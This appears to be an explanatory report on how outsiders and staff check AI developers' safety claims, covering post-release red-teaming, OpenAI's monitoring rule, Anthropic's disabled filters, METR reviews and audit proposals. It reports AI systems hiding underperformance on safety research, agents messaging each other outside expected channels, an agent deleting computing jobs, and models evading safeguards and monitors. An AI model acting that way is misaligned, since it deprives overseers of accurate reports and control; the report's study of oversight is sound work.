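OpenAI announced its new safety cases in the same month and presented them as part of its response to the Hugging Face incident. It is unclear whether OpenAI also reopened its September analysis of Astra. A revised analysis would need to explain how OpenAI can detect hidden underperformance and which earlier safety results, if any, depended on work Astra had done.

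## Checking AI developers' decisions against their safety documents

Only OpenAI's staff, or a reviewer with enough access, could tell whether OpenAI had reopened its analysis of Astra after the model's poor work on safety research. Developers and outside groups now use several kinds of checks, and what each can detect depends mostly on what the checker is allowed to see.

### Red-teaming that continues after release

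*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical AI assistant that could help a novice cause large-scale harm. The developer trains the assistant to refuse dangerous requests, filters its inputs and outputs, and bans users who repeatedly make such requests. The developer then claims that the expected harm from the assistant stays below a threshold, T. This threshold is a number, such as expected deaths per year, that replaces a label like "high risk" in a safety framework.

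To support the claim, experts write a set of harmful requests. A red team, which is a group paid to defeat the safeguards, tries to get them answered while the developer records how long this takes. The developer puts the times into a formula for the yearly risk:

R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* is the damage from a successful one, *f(t)* describes how long novices keep trying, and *p(t)* is the chance that an attempt lasting time *t* succeeds. Safeguards work by delaying success. Suppose a novice needs answers to 100 requests and can get through five a day. Without safeguards this takes 20 days. If evading the safeguards adds 40 days, it takes 60, and many novices will have given up by then. The developer also calculates R for a world without the assistant, and the difference between the two values is the risk that the assistant adds.

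The developer releases the assistant only if the risk estimate is below T. The red team keeps working after release, because the public will also look for ways past the safeguards. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) found that skilled attackers who had ten attempts could still get past safeguards about half the time. Each new method the red team finds, or buys on a black market, changes *p(t)* and therefore the risk estimate. If the developer predicts that the risk will exceed T, it has one month to repair the safeguards or restrict access.

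Whether a month is soon enough depends on how fast harm could follow. Clymer and colleagues simulated the worst case, in which somebody publishes a method that defeats every safeguard. The risk took three months to cross the threshold because novices would still need a long time to do damage. The developer would therefore have about two months to notice the method and one month to make repairs. If the red team took ten weeks to find it, the repair could come too late. The three months and the one month are both illustrative, and Clymer and colleagues call the latter arbitrary. They leave open what to do about attacks that need only a few days.

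They also describe the formula as a toy model with very uncertain inputs. If the developer's guess for *a* or *D* is wrong by a factor of ten, the risk estimate is too. Both numbers multiply the whole result, so they cancel out when the developer compares this month's estimate with last month's. The method is therefore better at showing that the risk has doubled than at showing that it is below T.

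### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI's main internal check monitors its models' behaviour. On 18 August 2026, after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI described a new monitoring system for training and testing. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. The investigators examine the model's actions and written reasoning for signs of theft, unauthorised access or attempts to defeat safeguards.

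OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. On-call staff who faced an alert like the one in June would now need a positive reason to let the activity continue.

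The rule covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. It also covers any use of Astra with tools. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. Before the incident, the company had monitored what it considered its riskiest work but left out some training runs and tests that used tools.

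Research at Anthropic and elsewhere has found that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect its real motives, as Fortune noted. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, answered that the company had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions in that reasoning. In early September, however, he acknowledged that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, according to Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială*. The system also looks at actions and internal activity, so it would not fail completely if the reasoning became useless.

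The rule covers a model's behaviour, but not whether the analysis behind its release still holds. If an alert showed Astra attacking a forbidden target during training, staff could follow the rule by pausing the run, fixing the network and restarting. But OpenAI had supported Astra's release with tests in which the model never went after such targets. Someone would still have to notice that the alert contradicts this evidence, which is easier if the company has already linked its alerts to claims in the safety case, as with a safety performance indicator.

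### Gaps in coverage at Anthropic

Monitoring only works where the developer has switched it on. Clymer and colleagues' argument depends on the safeguards staying in place throughout. They base this on the developer's own commitments and on their judgement that no outsider is likely to be both willing and able to remove the safeguards. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the company's filters against biological weapons did not run on its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 people had access through these platforms. The cause was inside the company, where a setting meant for internal use had turned off both the filters and the logging.

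A check such as regularly sending a forbidden request through every route to the model and confirming that the filter blocks it might have revealed this. Testing the public product harder would have taken much more work and would not have revealed it.

Checking only a small sample of activity causes a similar problem. A security commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), points out that Anthropic sampled only 0.2% of activity in the area where its models' cybersecurity incidents happened. With random sampling at that rate, an incident would have to span about 350 records for Anthropic to have an even chance of catching one of them. In another case, an agent outside Anthropic's monitoring deleted a large number of computing jobs. Staff found out from the deletion itself, and Anthropic has no monitoring record to confirm its belief that the agent made a mistake.

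In August, Anthropic revised its published analysis, raising its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" and citing the incidents in cybersecurity tests. It added that its arguments probably still supported "very low" and that the change reflected uncertainty. Anthropic was candid about this, but it didn't say which premise the incidents had weakened.

Anthropic also asked its model Mythos 5 to compare a draft of the August report with internal messages, documents and code. In 24 minutes the model produced several criticisms, including that one section was more reassuring than the full record supported. Anthropic published the criticisms and called them fair. Few human reviewers could read so much internal material, but a model has a conflict of interest when it reviews an assessment of models like itself. Its criticisms are still useful because staff can check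 them, but if it had found no problems, that would have been weak evidence that the draft was accurate.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR, one of the two groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack, has reviewed Anthropic's written arguments since 2025. That October, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argued in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the company's models posed a very low risk of sabotage. They published the report with an internal review and one by METR (2025), which had seen the unredacted draft.

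METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) assessed Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave METR five passages it had removed from the public version, a draft of its internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR rated each claim on whether Anthropic presented the evidence clearly, whether the reasoning was sound, and whether METR agreed. It agreed that the sabotage risk was very low but not negligible. It was uncertain whether Anthropic's tests could catch a model that was hiding bad goals, because a model may recognise that it is being tested and the tests had already missed some milder misbehaviour.

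Anthropic had listed the claims that must stay true for its assessment to cover later models. METR wanted to add the claim that no other major AI developer uses a Claude model at scale, because such a developer might have weaker safeguards. This claim is easy to overlook because a sales contract could make it false without anyone changing the model.

METR was more critical of a section in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, about the danger of AI automating scientific research. Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests for this ability, so the company relied mainly on surveying 16 staff about whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the most reassuring answer staff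 could choose was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. All 16 could have chosen it while believing the chance was 40%.

Five participants at first gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic followed up with them, but apparently not with the participants whose answers were reassuring. It then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR (2026) objected to this statement and expected Anthropic to correct it.

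METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but found that Anthropic's evidence did not establish this. METR relied instead on its own tests and on months of public use without a credible report of the model automating a dangerous field. NASA made a similar argument from uneventful shuttle flights, but the argument is stronger for the model because many users had a reason to try to automate research and would have advertised success. METR also cited uneventful public use when it reviewed the sabotage report, but the argument is weaker there because a model engaged in sabotage would try to hide it.

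Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the research review but did not, and it removed nothing from the text. It had also let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so outsiders would have noticed if the review never appeared. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but not vetoes.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The assessment period ended on 16 March, two months before OpenAI's agents began leaving messages for each other.

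### Assessors inside OpenAI

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside assessors the kind of access an employee has. On 16 November the company signed agreements with four organisations. In its announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said the organisations would receive some of the internal resources its researchers use, including source code, training data and monitoring systems.

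| Assessor | Task | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests missed in its largest reinforcement learning run | One run, and a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Apollo Research | Judge whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Four months; OpenAI chooses which staff it can interview |
| Transluce | Examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no publication of results about internal-only models |
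| Goodfire | Study what happens inside models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors can see. Mother Jones' parent company is suing OpenAI, but the limits the article describes appear in the published terms. Apollo's terms do include one good protection, which is that OpenAI cannot demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something its staff have said, Apollo can report the refusal.

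Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers it a larger gap that none of the four evaluators is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Transluce may come closest, since it will see documents from OpenAI's safety cases, and the two organisations intend a second assessment in early 2027 that would cover how test results affect release decisions. A fuller check could draw on California's lawsuit, which alleges about 80 incidents that showed a loss of control at OpenAI.

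### A proposal for audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes regular audits of whole companies. Auditors would interview staff and see non-public information, such as training processes and records of how managers made decisions. They would test the company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

The proposal has four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend the second level as a near-term goal for the leading developers, and say that nobody can yet carry out the third or fourth.

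Under the proposal, auditors would also state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding would lapse automatically if an important assumption failed. A major release or serious incident would trigger a new review. This would supply what reviewers found missing from DeepMind's scheming safety case. The proposal has not been tried in full, and some of its authors work for organisations that assess AI companies and would benefit from more demand for audits.

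### Scorecards and trackers

Outsiders without special access can compare published documents. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the 12 frameworks on each criterion would score 54%. The scores measure what companies have promised, so a company could score well while ignoring its framework.

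In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators that covered their conduct as well as their documents. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. No company scored above a D+ for preparing for threats to humanity's survival. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the reviewers also found that these four companies had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. An overall grade can show a general decline, but not whether a particular release was consistent with the company's framework.

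The Midas Project checks particular releases by comparing published policies with system cards and questioning the companies. It raised the disputes over GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3 Deep Think this way. From public documents, it can spot a missing evaluation or an undocumented exception. It would probably not have found Anthropic's missing filters, because the company's February report did not cover the platforms where they were missing.

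### Staff, and the dismissals of October 2026

Employees often know about a problem before anyone documents it, as the OpenAI team did when it noticed the agents' internet access in May. An outside reviewer may depend on these employees to learn which records to ask for.

On 1 October 2026 it emerged that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for the METR investigation. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information and broken clear policies. After they published a letter on 8 October, the company added that it had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" (Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*), but it did not describe the breach. It denied dismissing anyone for raising concerns and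 said it agreed with the researchers about keeping models monitorable.

The researchers believe that OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. In posts quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that talking to METR was his job, but that a manager had blamed the way he did it, giving no details and putting nothing in writing. Balesni said OpenAI had told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denied leaking intellectual property. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, the three said they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives. Wang had also told an executive when she accidentally opened a sensitive email.

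The public evidence is not enough to determine who is right. OpenAI may have a good reason for the dismissals that it cannot publish without revealing confidential information, and the researchers may not know everything the investigation found. Either way, the dismissals could make monitoring worse, because other employees do not know what they can safely tell an assessor. OpenAI could reduce that uncertainty by giving staff a written list of what they can share and naming someone who can answer questions about unclear cases the same day.

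### Objections and replies

Some people doubt that reviews can keep up with AI models. METR began reviewing Anthropic's research section on 6 March and published its review nine weeks later, on 8 May. By then Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the report nor the review covered. A full review of every model would probably always be late. A reviewer can save time by listing what the last analysis relied on and checking only what the new model changes, as reactor operators do when they modify a pump. This fails when a new model differs in so many ways that little of the old analysis still applies. The developer then needs a new analysis before release, however long that takes.

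Vague thresholds are harder to deal with. All 12 companies in the comparison by Stelling and colleagues scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and most used phrases like "as appropriate" for important actions such as pausing development. Clymer and colleagues show that a developer can set a numerical threshold, though a precise threshold is of limited use when the risk estimate is mostly guesswork. A reviewer can also ask the developer to record, before the test results arrive, how it interprets an ambiguous rule.

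Rewording a threshold can also hide a problem. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to apply to AI that could "significantly help" dangerous people. It now applies to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise. In August the company said its models might give such people significant uplift but did not meet the new threshold. Someone who checked only the current wording would see no breach, but the old wording might have required further safeguards.

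A third complaint is that auditors may only confirm that a company follows weak rules. Brundage and colleagues also worry that audits could become a box-ticking exercise. They propose letting auditors choose their own criteria and creating a non-profit body, working to government-approved standards, that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Until such a body exists, a company can mostly choose its reviewers and their terms. Checking compliance is still worthwhile, because outsiders have little reason to trust a company with a stronger rule if it can't show that it followed its own weak one.

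### A one-page check for reviewers

A reviewer can ask these six questions about a release, a restart after an incident or a decision to continue operating. The last column applies them to Anthropic's missing filters, using The Next Web's account.

| Question | What to look for | Anthropic's missing filters |
|---|---|---|
| What did the developer claim? | The exact claim, in the version in force on the day of the decision | In February 2026, that the risk was "very low" |
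| What has changed? | New models, users, tools or safeguards, and any rewording of the rules | The filters had been off since May 2025, so the claim was doubtful from the start |
| What did the incident refute? | A premise of the argument, not just the part that broke | That the analysis covered every route by which people used the models |
| What did the developer newly analyse? | Evidence gathered since the incident that could have gone against the developer | A model screened every message users had sent; staff read 62 flagged transcripts and 30 others, and found no clearly concerning misuse |
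| Who agreed? | A named person or body with the power to refuse | Anthropic changed the February rating to "low"; its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, could have requested an outside review but had not |
| When does the answer expire? | A date, and the events that would end it sooner | The report covers events up to 15 July 2026; Anthropic thinks other unknown gaps are now more likely, so finding one should reopen the question |

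If the third row is blank, the reviewer should give little weight to the fourth, since the new tests may have examined the wrong premise. If nobody with the power to refuse the decision has approved it, or if it has no end date, the reviewer should treat the decision as temporary and ask which compensatory measures apply until someone supplies the missing approval or end date.
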